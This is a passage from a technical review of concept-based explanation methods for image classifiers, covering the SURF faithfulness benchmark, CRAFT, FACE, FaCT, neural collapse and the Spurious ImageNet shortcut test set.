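No one knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests on explanations whose order of faithfulness was known. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a dataset of pictures in 101 classes. The first explanation was perfect because it used the classifier's own final weights. For the second, they kept the directions from those weights but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. For the third, they drew the directions at random as well. A good test should give no error for the perfect explanation and larger errors as the explanation becomes more random. The table shows the probability error and, in brackets, the share of pictures on which the surrogate's top class matched the classifier's.

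| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
| ICE | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

Only SURF got worse at each step. Its result for random importances shows that agreement on the top class can be a misleading measure of faithfulness, since agreement stayed at 97.5 per cent while the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. Agreement probably stayed high because the winning class is often the only one with a large positive score, so multiplying that score by a positive random number still leaves the class on top. The order of the other classes was almost entirely lost. The rank correlation between the two sets of logits fell from 1, meaning identical order, to 0.13.

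ConceptSHAP's surrogate got a higher completeness score with random directions than with the classifier's own directions. Random directions may score high because many random projections of an activation together preserve much of its information, and a trained network can learn to predict the class from them. A high completeness score therefore doesn't establish that the concepts mean anything.

The low score for the perfect explanation looks more like a failure of training, because its coefficients are the logits on a different scale. In an earlier version of the paper, Kumar and Ahuja used a different recipe and a modified ResNet-50 to train a similar network, which matched the top class 95.8 per cent of the time. So this part of the comparison may be unfair to ConceptSHAP, though the result for random directions would be damaging on its own.

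### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50. They gave each method five concepts per class (five subspaces for MCD and HU-MCD), fitted the explanations on training pictures and evaluated them on test pictures. The last row repeats the result for random directions and importances.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
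|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Five of the seven methods nearly always identify the winning class. By the stricter measures, even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth of the probability, and its rank correlation is only 0.366. Sparse autoencoders also perform best on two other networks, VGG11 and Inception-V3, though on VGG11 most methods have probability errors above 0.5.

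In another task, a MobileNetV2 trained on celebrity photographs predicted which attributes a face has. MCD matched 96.6 per cent of the network's yes-or-no answers, the sparse autoencoder 81.9 per cent and ICE 76.1 per cent. ConceptSHAP and CDISCO matched about 51 per cent, no better than random guessing, and CRAFT matched 19.6 per cent.

CRAFT's result is too far below chance to be noise. Its coefficients and Sobol importances are never negative, so their products can't add up to a negative score, but a network usually gives an absent attribute a negative score. A surrogate like this would predict "present" every time, and would match the network only on the minority of attributes that the network predicts are present in a face.

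The last task was to estimate a person's age with a vision transformer. Most of the methods couldn't run on it. ICE and CRAFT need non-negative activations, ConceptSHAP applies only to classification, and MCD and HU-MCD were incompatible with the network. The sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years on average.

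Adding concepts did not reliably reduce the errors. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of them. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which the curve flattens. HU-MCD did better than MCD only when both had few concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues had reported, using a deletion test, that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, so the two kinds of test can rank the methods differently.

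Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. First, most of the methods learn the concepts of a class only from pictures of that class. The "lamp" concepts, for example, were never fitted to pictures of zebras, but SURF uses them to compute the lamp logit of every zebra picture. Second, a single direction captures less of an activation than a subspace does. MCD and HU-MCD also have separate concepts for each class, but they represent each concept as a subspace.

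The other reason is that most methods never require their concepts to reproduce the logits. ConceptSHAP's only target is accuracy. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full logit, but only by including a remainder that nobody can interpret and the reader doesn't see. Kumar and Ahuja explain in their appendix that they set MCD's remainder to zero for the benchmark. That seems right for a test of what the reader is shown, and it measures how much is lost by leaving the remainder out of the bar chart.

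### Whether the comparison is fair

CRAFT identifies the top class 90.6 per cent of the time, but its logit error and probability error are almost the same as those of the random explanation. With random directions, the surrogate's logits are close to zero and all the classes get similar probabilities, so 0.88 is roughly the error of a uniform guess. CRAFT's logits are probably in a sensible order at the top but on far too small a scale, which suggests a problem with the weights in the surrogate.

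We would expect this if Sobol indices act as multipliers. In a linear layer they are shares that sum to 1, so the surrogate's logit is a weighted average of the coefficients rather than a sum of contributions. Adding concepts makes the shares smaller, which may also be why CRAFT didn't improve with more concepts.

In the zebra and horse example, the substitution changes the predicted class. The picture's coefficients were 5 for the body, 2 for stripes and 1 for the saddle, and the true logits were 3.0 for "zebra" and 2.7 for "horse". The Sobol indices for "zebra" are 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18, which give the surrogate a logit of 3.3. For "horse" they are 0.97, 0.004 and 0.03, which give 4.9. The surrogate therefore predicts "horse" and gives "zebra" a probability of 17 per cent instead of 57. Since the dictionary leaves no residual and using the slopes as importances would reproduce both logits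 exactly, all of the error comes from treating shares of variance as weights.

TCAV scores have a similar problem. In the penultimate layer they can only be 0 or 1, so a surrogate that uses them can only add up coefficients, without weighting or subtracting any. In their appendix, Kumar and Ahuja attribute ICE's importances to "the TCAV method", so it's unclear whether they used this score or, like Zhang and colleagues, the slope itself. For MCD they used the exact slopes, because these allow "faithful reconstruction of the output using our surrogate". They don't describe rescaling the other methods' scores to match the logits, or say how they set the importances for the sparse autoencoder.

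MCD's lead over CRAFT therefore can't be attributed to better concepts alone. But the benchmark does show that CRAFT's users can't work out the classifier's output from the coefficients and Sobol bars. The chart includes no warning against trying to do this.

An experiment in the earlier version of the paper separates the two causes. Kumar and Ahuja kept each method's directions and fitted new importance scores to minimise the logit error. They used a ResNet-50 without average pooling, and 49 concepts per class for each method. PCA and K-means don't produce importance scores, so each of their concepts started with a score of 1.

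| Method | Probability error, original importances | Probability error, fitted importances |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.879 | 0.216 |
| ICE | 0.977 | 0.308 |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.870 | 0.631 |
| CDISCO | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| K-means | 0.120 | 0.534 |

For ICE and CRAFT, much of the error disappeared, which suggests that the importance scores were largely responsible for it. Kumar and Ahuja suggested at the time that existing methods may find faithful directions but score them badly. The remaining error may also have a cause other than the directions. The fit minimised the logit error averaged over all the classes, which can mean fitting the predicted class poorly, and this apparently happened with K-means.

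The same version also shows how a low error can mislead. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with average pooling, NMF with a single concept per class and every importance set to 1 had a probability error of 0.171, lower than any method achieved in the published benchmark, and matched the top class 97.9 per cent of the time. But a single NMF direction for a class is close to the average activation of its pictures, so the coefficient mostly measures how typical a picture is of the class. The explanation doesn't use the classifier's weights w_c. It is in effect a second classifier, and it agrees with the first because both are usually right. Its logit error was large, at 2.80, which is a good reason to report both errors. But even if both were small, they would show only that the explanation predicts the output, and the classifier could be reaching the same output in another way.

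Judging class-specific concepts on all the classes is easier to defend. Probabilities depend on every logit, and an explanation of why the network chose "zebra" over "horse" has to get both logits about right. But SURF computes the horse logit from the horse dictionary, while people who use CRAFT or ICE to explain a zebra picture would normally look only at the zebra dictionary. They could get every logit from that dictionary by multiplying its coefficients by v_k·w_c for each class c, as ICE's surrogate does. SURF therefore tests 101 dictionaries at once, most of them on pictures they were not meant to explain. A method can fail this test and still account well for the logit of the predicted class.

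How well an explanation reproduces the network also depends on the test pictures. In the earlier version, Kumar and Ahuja applied explanations fitted on Caltech-101 to small grey pictures of clothing. ICE with fitted importances matched the network's top class 53 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent. They also made slight changes to 100 pictures, designed to make the surrogate and the network disagree. With importances fitted separately for each position in the picture, the average probability error of the PCA explanation rose from 0.038 to 0.627. The error rose from 0.009 to 0.388 even for an explanation whose directions they had trained to reproduce the logits. A low error on ordinary test pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on unusual ones, which are often the pictures people want explained.

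### Training the dictionary to preserve predictions

A direct remedy for an unfaithful dictionary is to take the predictions into account when fitting it. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, added a second term to the NMF objective. With P for the classifier's probabilities on the real activations A, and Q for its probabilities on the rebuilt activations UV, their method minimises

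½‖A − UV‖² + λ·KL(P‖Q)

where U and V have no negative entries. The first term is half the usual squared error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p_c log(p_c/q_c), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much the predictions count. The standard update rules for NMF don't work with the extra term, so FACE alternates small gradient steps for U and V and sets any negative entries to zero.

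The extra term in FACE addresses the weakness shown by r·w_c. Ordinary NMF penalises errors of the same length equally, while FACE penalises an error more if it changes the prediction. This makes a feature that varies little but decides the class less likely to end up in the residual.

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt their activations with each method and passed them through the final layer. FACE kept the right label for every picture in all the classes they showed. CRAFT and ICE lost accuracy in several classes, and CRAFT kept the right label for only 40 per cent of the "train" pictures. The problem with using Sobol indices as weights can't explain CRAFT's failure, because this test doesn't use the importance scores. For at least some classes, CRAFT's directions leave out information the classifier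 needs to assign the right label.

Bhusal and colleagues also derive a guarantee from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

Σ_c |p_c − q_c| ≤ √(2·KL)

Half of the left-hand side is SURF's probability error, so a divergence of 0.02 means that replacing the activation with its reconstruction causes a probability error of at most 0.1. The size of the divergence depends on the fit, and the bound covers only pictures for which someone has measured the divergence. FACE adjusts the coefficients of the fitted pictures to match their known predictions, so agreement on those pictures is partly a result of the fitting, and new pictures are a harder test.

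They also argue that the extra term makes the classifier behave almost linearly around the rebuilt activation. This doesn't follow, because two sets of probabilities can agree at one point while the softmax curves just as much as before. In this layer, the logits are linear in the concepts regardless of the extra term. The divergence can also be small when the logits of unlikely classes are badly wrong, which is why Kumar and Ahuja measured logits as well as probabilities.

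Preserving predictions can change the explanation. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that FACE is closer to what the network uses. That conclusion would be stronger if the dictionary were unique, but both terms of FACE's objective depend only on UV, so another non-negative dictionary may give the same UV and rank the head first. FACE also still ranks its concepts by Sobol index, so its importance scores wouldn't add up to a logit either.

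### Auditing the concept values

All of these tests take the coefficients as given and check the step from concepts to classes. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits the step from the picture to the concepts and applies the method to photographs of the retina, where the concepts are lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The audit alters regions of a photograph and records how much the value of each concept changes. It then fits a surrogate that predicts this change from the regions altered, giving more weight to altered versions that stay close to the original. The surrogate is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

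The audit scores whether the influential regions match the concept's actual location, how well the surrogate fits, and how faithful, stable and consistent the concept's response is. Mollapour and colleagues compared concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with those from a vision-language model. MedSAM's concepts were better located, and its surrogate fitted best, explaining 85 per cent of the variance in the concept's response. The vision-language model's vessel concept was more faithful, and the model was more stable under some kinds of image fault.

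This did not produce a single ranking of the two sources, which is a useful result because a concept can be in the right place and still be unstable. But the 85 per cent measures how well the audit's own surrogate predicts a concept value, and does not involve any classifier's decision. The method also depends on altering pixels, so it is open to the objection that altered pictures may resemble nothing the model has processed. And it treats the model as a closed box, so it can show that a lesion score depends on a certain region, but not how the layers in between turned that region into a score.

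## Tracing a concept back to the image and to earlier layers

A ResNet-50 has 50 layers with trained weights, and the exact formula for contributions covers only the last one. The other 49 turn pixels into the activation h, which determines the coefficients. Suppose someone names a direction "wheel" because its strongest examples all show wheels, and it contributes 3.0 to the logit for "sports car". That number is correct regardless of what in the image made the coefficient large. Most pictures of wheels also show a road, so the coefficient may come mainly from asphalt. It would then be high for an empty street and low for a car hanging from a crane. Neither deleting coefficients nor SURF would reveal the mistake, because both tests start from the activation. Finding it requires tracing the concept back to pixels or to features in earlier layers.

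### Neural collapse

The penultimate layer may also be a poor place to look for parts and textures. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified every training picture correctly. They observed four changes across three network designs and seven datasets, and called them neural collapse. Let μ_c be the mean activation of the training pictures in class c, and μ the mean over all classes.

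1. The activations of each class bunch around their mean, so h approaches μ_c.
2. The vectors μ_c − μ become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The class weights line up with the means, so w_c becomes proportional to μ_c − μ.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to h.

If the collapse were complete, every training picture of a zebra would have the same activation, so a single direction could reconstruct them all. Splitting that direction into "stripes", "mane" and "legs" would give every picture the same three coefficients, even if the zebra's legs were outside the frame. The equal angles would also erase the similarity between related classes, so a zebra picture would get the same logit for "horse" as for "fire engine". *Hypernym Bias* (2025) notes that fully collapsed activations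 hold no information about which classes are related. It describes collapse as the final stage of a process in which a network separates broad categories before narrow ones.

ImageNet classifiers fall well short of this. Papyan and colleagues used only 600 pictures per ImageNet class, about half the usual number, without random crops or flips. Even so, their results show more variation within ImageNet classes than between them, according to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the variation within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variation between them.

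Zhu and colleagues also divide the typical distance of an activation from its class mean by the length of that mean. The ratio is 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST and, according to an earlier study they cite, 0.33 for ImageNet. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task and to the ordinary practices of varying the training pictures and stopping early. At a ratio of 0.33, the class mean still accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the squared length of a typical activation, and the differences between pictures of the same class, such as two pictures of zebras, account for the remaining 10 per cent.

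Other measurements also show partial collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on two smaller datasets, one of birds and one of celebrity faces. The variation within classes fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that the trend towards collapse appears in many architectures long before collapse is complete.

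The effect is also weaker for new pictures, which are usually the ones people want explained. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, did not collapse on test pictures. In the AIhub interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers who study the phenomenon said they do observe it on test data, but at a much slower rate.

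Even activations that look collapsed can retain detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. The activations formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues separated the smaller clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. It sorted test pictures into the ten original classes with 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

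Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so this is easier than separating a muzzle from a tail, and it shows only that the information is present. If the differences within a class are tiny, they barely change the logit, and a dictionary could miss all of them and still have a very low reconstruction error.

Pictures of a class may also reach nearly the same activation in different ways. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examined plain networks with six hidden layers. As the final activations collapsed, the networks' connectivity patterns became more variable within each class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this increase was concentrated in the last two layers. These networks are much simpler than a ResNet-50, but the result suggests that similar final activations don't guarantee that a network processed two pictures in the same way.

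### Why the last layer gets the best scores

In 2023, Fel and colleagues defended the common choice of the last layer because their measures of extraction and importance both tended to improve towards the end of a ResNet-50. But a fully collapsed layer would also score well on most of the extraction measures, even though the only concept it could provide for zebra pictures would be "zebra". One direction per class would reconstruct the activations with zero error, and every run would find the same directions. Because the rebuilt activations would match the real ones exactly, the layer would also get perfect scores on the two measures of realism.

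The importance results have a different explanation. Scores that are provably optimal in the penultimate layer can only approximate the non-linear computation that follows an earlier block, so they may do badly there even if that block's concepts are good.

A layer that is easier to explain can be less informative. The network computes h from the earlier layers alone, so h can't contain anything about the image that they lack, and it may have lost a good deal. The penultimate layer is the best place to find out how much a feature added to a class score, but finding out what the feature consists of requires examining earlier layers.

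### Splitting a concept into earlier ones

CRAFT traces a concept back to an earlier layer by splitting it into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues designed this procedure for concepts that make no sense to a viewer, assuming that the later layers have blended several concepts into one. They take the 10 per cent of crops with the largest coefficients for the concept, compute the activations of those crops in an earlier layer, and run NMF again. The new directions are the sub-concepts, which the user can split again in the same way. Explaining a whole class is the first step of this recursion, since it decomposes the pictures that the network grouped under one label, using their activations in an earlier layer.

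Thirty-six machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople took the intruder test for sub-concepts as well as whole concepts. In a second task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the broader concept it came from.

| Result | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
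| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in finding intruders was statistically significant for laypeople but not for experts. Both groups clearly preferred sub-concepts, though a narrower set of similar crops would probably fit a crop better whatever method produced the set.

Neither task tests whether the network builds the late concept out of the sub-concepts. Suppose the crops for "wheel" split into "tyre", "hubcap" and "road" in an earlier layer. The later layers might still compute the wheel coefficient from the tyre alone. The recursion describes only what the strongest examples contain, and omits the weaker examples and the weights that connect the two layers.

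### Heatmaps for a concept

CRAFT also shows where in a picture a concept is, by applying ordinary heatmap methods to the concept's coefficient instead of the class score. The difficulty is that NMF has no simple formula for the coefficients of a new picture. They are the solution of an optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖h − uV‖² over all u with no negative entries

Fel and colleagues get around this with implicit differentiation, which finds the slope of a solution from the conditions that the solution must satisfy. The result is easy to write down if the set S of concepts with non-zero coefficients stays the same under a small change in h. With V_S for the directions of those concepts,

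u_S = h V_Sᵀ (V_S V_Sᵀ)⁻¹

This is linear in h, so its derivative is a constant matrix, and concepts with a coefficient of zero have a derivative of zero. The chain rule combines this matrix with the derivative of h with respect to the pixels to give the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the pixels. A user can also avoid derivatives by hiding parts of the image and solving for the coefficients again.

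The heatmap depends on the whole dictionary. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 1) had coefficients of 2 and 1 for the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Raising the second neuron by 0.5 changes the coefficients to 1.5 and 1.5, so pixels that excite this neuron lower the coefficient of the concept (1, 0). If the other direction were (0, 1), the same pixels would have no effect on that coefficient.

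The heatmaps are also approximate. Slopes describe the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, and Fel and colleagues note that they are noisy in large vision networks. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) says that maps from gradient-based methods often depend only weakly on a network's trained weights and behave more like edge detectors. The heatmaps can also be coarse. CRAFT's examples use Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by their slopes. In the last block of a ResNet, these maps have only 7 by 7 positions. Each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, but the network computes its value from a much larger area, so a bright patch over a wheel could be caused by the road around it.

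### A network whose concepts add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid these approximations by changing the classifier. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no added constants. For an input x and a weight vector ŵ of length 1, a B-cos neuron computes

(ŵ·x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

With B above 1, the second factor shrinks the output unless ŵ and x point in nearly the same direction. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they respond to. Once x is known, the second factor is just a number, so the layer multiplies x by a matrix W̃(x) that depends on x. A stack of such layers does the same, because the product of the matrices is another matrix:

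output = W̃(x) x

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues put a TopK sparse autoencoder, also without constants, between two layers of a trained B-cos network. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activation, so FaCT throws the residual away and the concepts alone determine the logits. Each logit is then a sum over all concepts k and positions p in the feature map:

z_c = Σ_k Σ_p W̃_kp u_kp

A concept's contribution is its sum over positions, which can be computed in any layer. The same arithmetic splits a coefficient into contributions from pixels, or a late concept into contributions from earlier ones, a link that CRAFT's recursion lacks. In the example of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept contributes 4.3 per cent of the logit, and an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9 per cent of a late "wheel" concept.

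"Exact" here means that the contributions add up to the output, but removing one doesn't necessarily change the output by that amount. For example, with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the product ŵ·x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, and all of it comes from the first entry. But if the second entry falls from 4 to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3, so the second entry lowered the output even though its contribution was zero. This can't happen in the final linear layer of an ordinary classifier, because the weights don't depend on the image.

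The contributions are still a good guide to which concepts matter. On 50 ImageNet classes, deleting concepts in order of contribution reduced the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them by slope or Sobol index, especially in earlier layers. Part of the fall in accuracy came from a few concepts that are active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts hold an average activation that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. When they exempted them from deletion, the ranking by contribution still did best.

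FaCT uses one dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts for all classes, which helps explain mistakes. It misclassified one picture of basketball as volleyball, and the concepts for the ball, jerseys, sports shirts and limbs added to the logits of both sports. CRAFT uses a separate dictionary for each class. For the same picture, it gave each sport a similar "floor" concept, with nothing to link the two.

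### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

Checking concepts against annotated object parts fails when nobody has annotated the part, such as a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C²-score instead, which relies on DINOv2. For each picture I, they average the DINOv2 features of all the pixels, weighted by the concept's heatmap, to get a vector E_I. If s_I is the share of the concept's total activation that falls in picture I, then

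consistency = Σ_{I≠J} s_I s_J cos(E_I, E_J)

The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a random heatmap. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the score was 0.37 for FaCT, compared with 0.09 for single neurons of the B-cos network.

FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but that comparison is less fair. The score subtracts the consistency of a random heatmap, which is about 0.40 when all the pictures come from one class and almost zero across ImageNet. CRAFT's concepts each belong to one class, so they lose about 0.40 and can't score much above 0.60. FaCT's concepts lose almost nothing, even though some of them, such as "fox head", respond to only one or two classes and also benefit from the similarity between pictures of the same class.

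In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts from a DenseNet-121 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each concept was shown with the ten images that activated it most strongly. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 single neurons for comparison. Participants rated the FaCT concepts much higher than the neurons in both layers. For concepts from the late layer, every participant's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

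Different participants saw the same FaCT concepts with and without heatmaps. The heatmaps raised ratings most in the early layer, by about 0.5 points on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, and one for backgrounds gained 3. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot this comparison for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Concepts picked for their low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them, so the heatmaps may account for only part of the gains. The study measured whether the pictures seemed to participants to share a meaning, but didn't test whether participants could predict what the network would do.

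### The price of exact tracing

Adding the concepts reduces accuracy and speed only slightly. On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3 per cent below that of the same B-cos networks without autoencoders, for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. With the concepts added, a DenseNet-121 took 112 seconds instead of 104 to process 50,000 pictures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also plot ordinary networks and describe FaCT as competitive. But the 3 per cent doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers, which matters to anyone who would otherwise use an ordinary ResNet-50.

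FaCT also doesn't guarantee that its concepts are meaningful. Some received low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate. Exact pixel contributions can show that a "wheel" concept relies on road pixels, but someone still has to look at the heatmaps and change the name.

FaCT's largest drawback is that a FaCT model can explain only its own classifications. That may be a good trade-off for someone choosing a new classifier, since the explanation and the classifier are the same computation. But it doesn't help a hospital or carmaker that already uses an ordinary network. Training a FaCT model on the same pictures would produce a different classifier, whose "wheel" concept might respond to tyres while the old network's responds to asphalt. Explaining the old network would still require approximate heatmaps, checked against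 pictures that show wheels without roads and pictures that show roads without wheels.

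## Finding shortcuts and confirming that the classifier uses them

The most practical use of concept directions is to find shortcuts, as in testing a "wheel" concept on pictures of empty streets. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object, such as the feeder in many photographs of hummingbirds. To find one, a researcher can look for a direction that adds to the logit of a class and check whether the pictures that score highest along it share something other than the object. The researcher can then test whether the classifier uses this feature by running it on new pictures that contain the feature without the object.

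In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for shortcuts in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a shortcut harmful if it can trigger the label on its own, as when a classifier labels a feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird". A classifier can reasonably be more confident about a hummingbird when it is next to a feeder, since people use context too. Shortcuts also cause errors when two classes share them. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

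### Principal components of a single class

Neuhaus and colleagues find their directions with PCA, but they first weight the activations by their importance to the class. For class c, they multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w_c:

ψ = (w_c1 h_1, w_c2 h_2, …)

The entries of ψ add up to the logit, apart from the constant b_c. They compute ψ for every training picture of the class, subtract the mean ψ̄ and find the principal components v_1, v_2 and so on. The contribution of component l is

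α_l = (1·v_l) × ((ψ − ψ̄)·v_l)

Here 1 is a vector of ones, so 1·v_l is the sum of the entries of v_l. It gives the amount by which a step along the component raises the logit. The other factor measures how far the picture lies from the class average in that direction. With all the components included there is no residual, so

z_c = Σ_l α_l + 1·ψ̄ + b_c

The last two terms are the same for every picture. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a picture's ψ differs from the class average by (3, 1), and the components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The components contribute 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. These add up to 4, the amount by which the picture's logit exceeds the class average.

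Because of the weighting, a neuron with a weight of zero for the class has no effect on these components. But as with ordinary PCA, a shortcut that is equally strong in every training picture might not show up in any component.

### Choosing and labelling the suspects

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect, so Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 with the largest variance. For each one, they altered a plain grey image, within a fixed limit, to make α_l as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose generated images received the highest probability for the class. The method only works with an adversarially robust classifier, meaning one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because the images generated with an ordinary classifier look like noise.

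A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the largest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as a shortcut only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, the five pictures consistently contained the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, of which 322, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

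For "hummingbird", one generated image showed a feeder and no bird. A feeder was clearly visible in only about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15 per cent, so a shortcut doesn't have to appear in most pictures of a class.

The evidence so far suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the classifier uses feeders to recognise hummingbirds. The training pictures with the strongest activations contain both a feeder and a hummingbird, so we can't tell from them whether a feeder alone would be enough. The generated image is better evidence, but it is artificial and comes from a robust network that classifies only 57 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, and other classifiers might not have the same fault.

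### Pictures of the shortcut without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by α_l. For each example they illustrate, they went through the top 625 pictures that the robust network had assigned to the class. They kept those that didn't show the class's object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 pictures per class (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car", where the shortcut was graffiti). Many of the "hummingbird" pictures showed red flowers instead of feeders, so "feeder" was too narrow a name for the direction.

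They then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures of one shortcut for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the shortcut and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to assign the picture to that object's class.

New pictures that contain the shortcut but not the object can confirm that the classifier uses the shortcut, because an absent object can't be the reason for the label. The label comes from running each picture through the whole network and comparing the scores of all the classes, so the result doesn't depend on the dictionary, the residual or the importance score, or on whether the direction that led to the pictures was well chosen. Anyone can also use the pictures to test a classifier whose directions nobody has examined.

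The pictures were chosen partly because classifiers got them wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often classifiers mislabel ordinary photographs of feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a small check without this filter, using ten pictures each of feeders, buildings by canals and American flags. The robust network labelled 21 of the 30 as "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole".

ImageNet also has no class for feeders, so the classifier had to give some wrong answer. The most convincing pictures show bees on feeders, because "bee" is an ImageNet class and all four classifiers still chose "hummingbird".

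A photograph that contains a suspected shortcut also contains other things, such as leaves and sky, that could affect the label. Adding the shortcut to an existing picture avoids this problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured patch on training pictures of dogs, then pasted the same patch onto test pictures of ships. If the label changes from "ship" to "dog" when only the patch has been added, the patch caused the change. This works well for patches and watermarks, but a forest or a canal is much harder to add realistically.

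### How other classifiers do

Neuhaus and colleagues score a classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random test picture of the real object gets a higher probability for the class than a random picture of the shortcut alone. A classifier that doesn't rely on the shortcut should score 1, and one that can't tell the two kinds of picture apart scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes for three designs and three kinds of training. ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes.

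| Classifier | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

The robust network that supplied the components scored 0.630. Since the same shortcuts mislead networks of very different designs, Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the problem more to the training pictures than to the networks. The larger collection probably helps because it has separate classes for some of the shortcuts, including bird feeders and flags, so training teaches a network to tell them apart from the object. Part of the benefit disappears when the network is trained again on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Networks trained on much larger sets did no better, and the best of them with ImageNet's classes scored 0.924.

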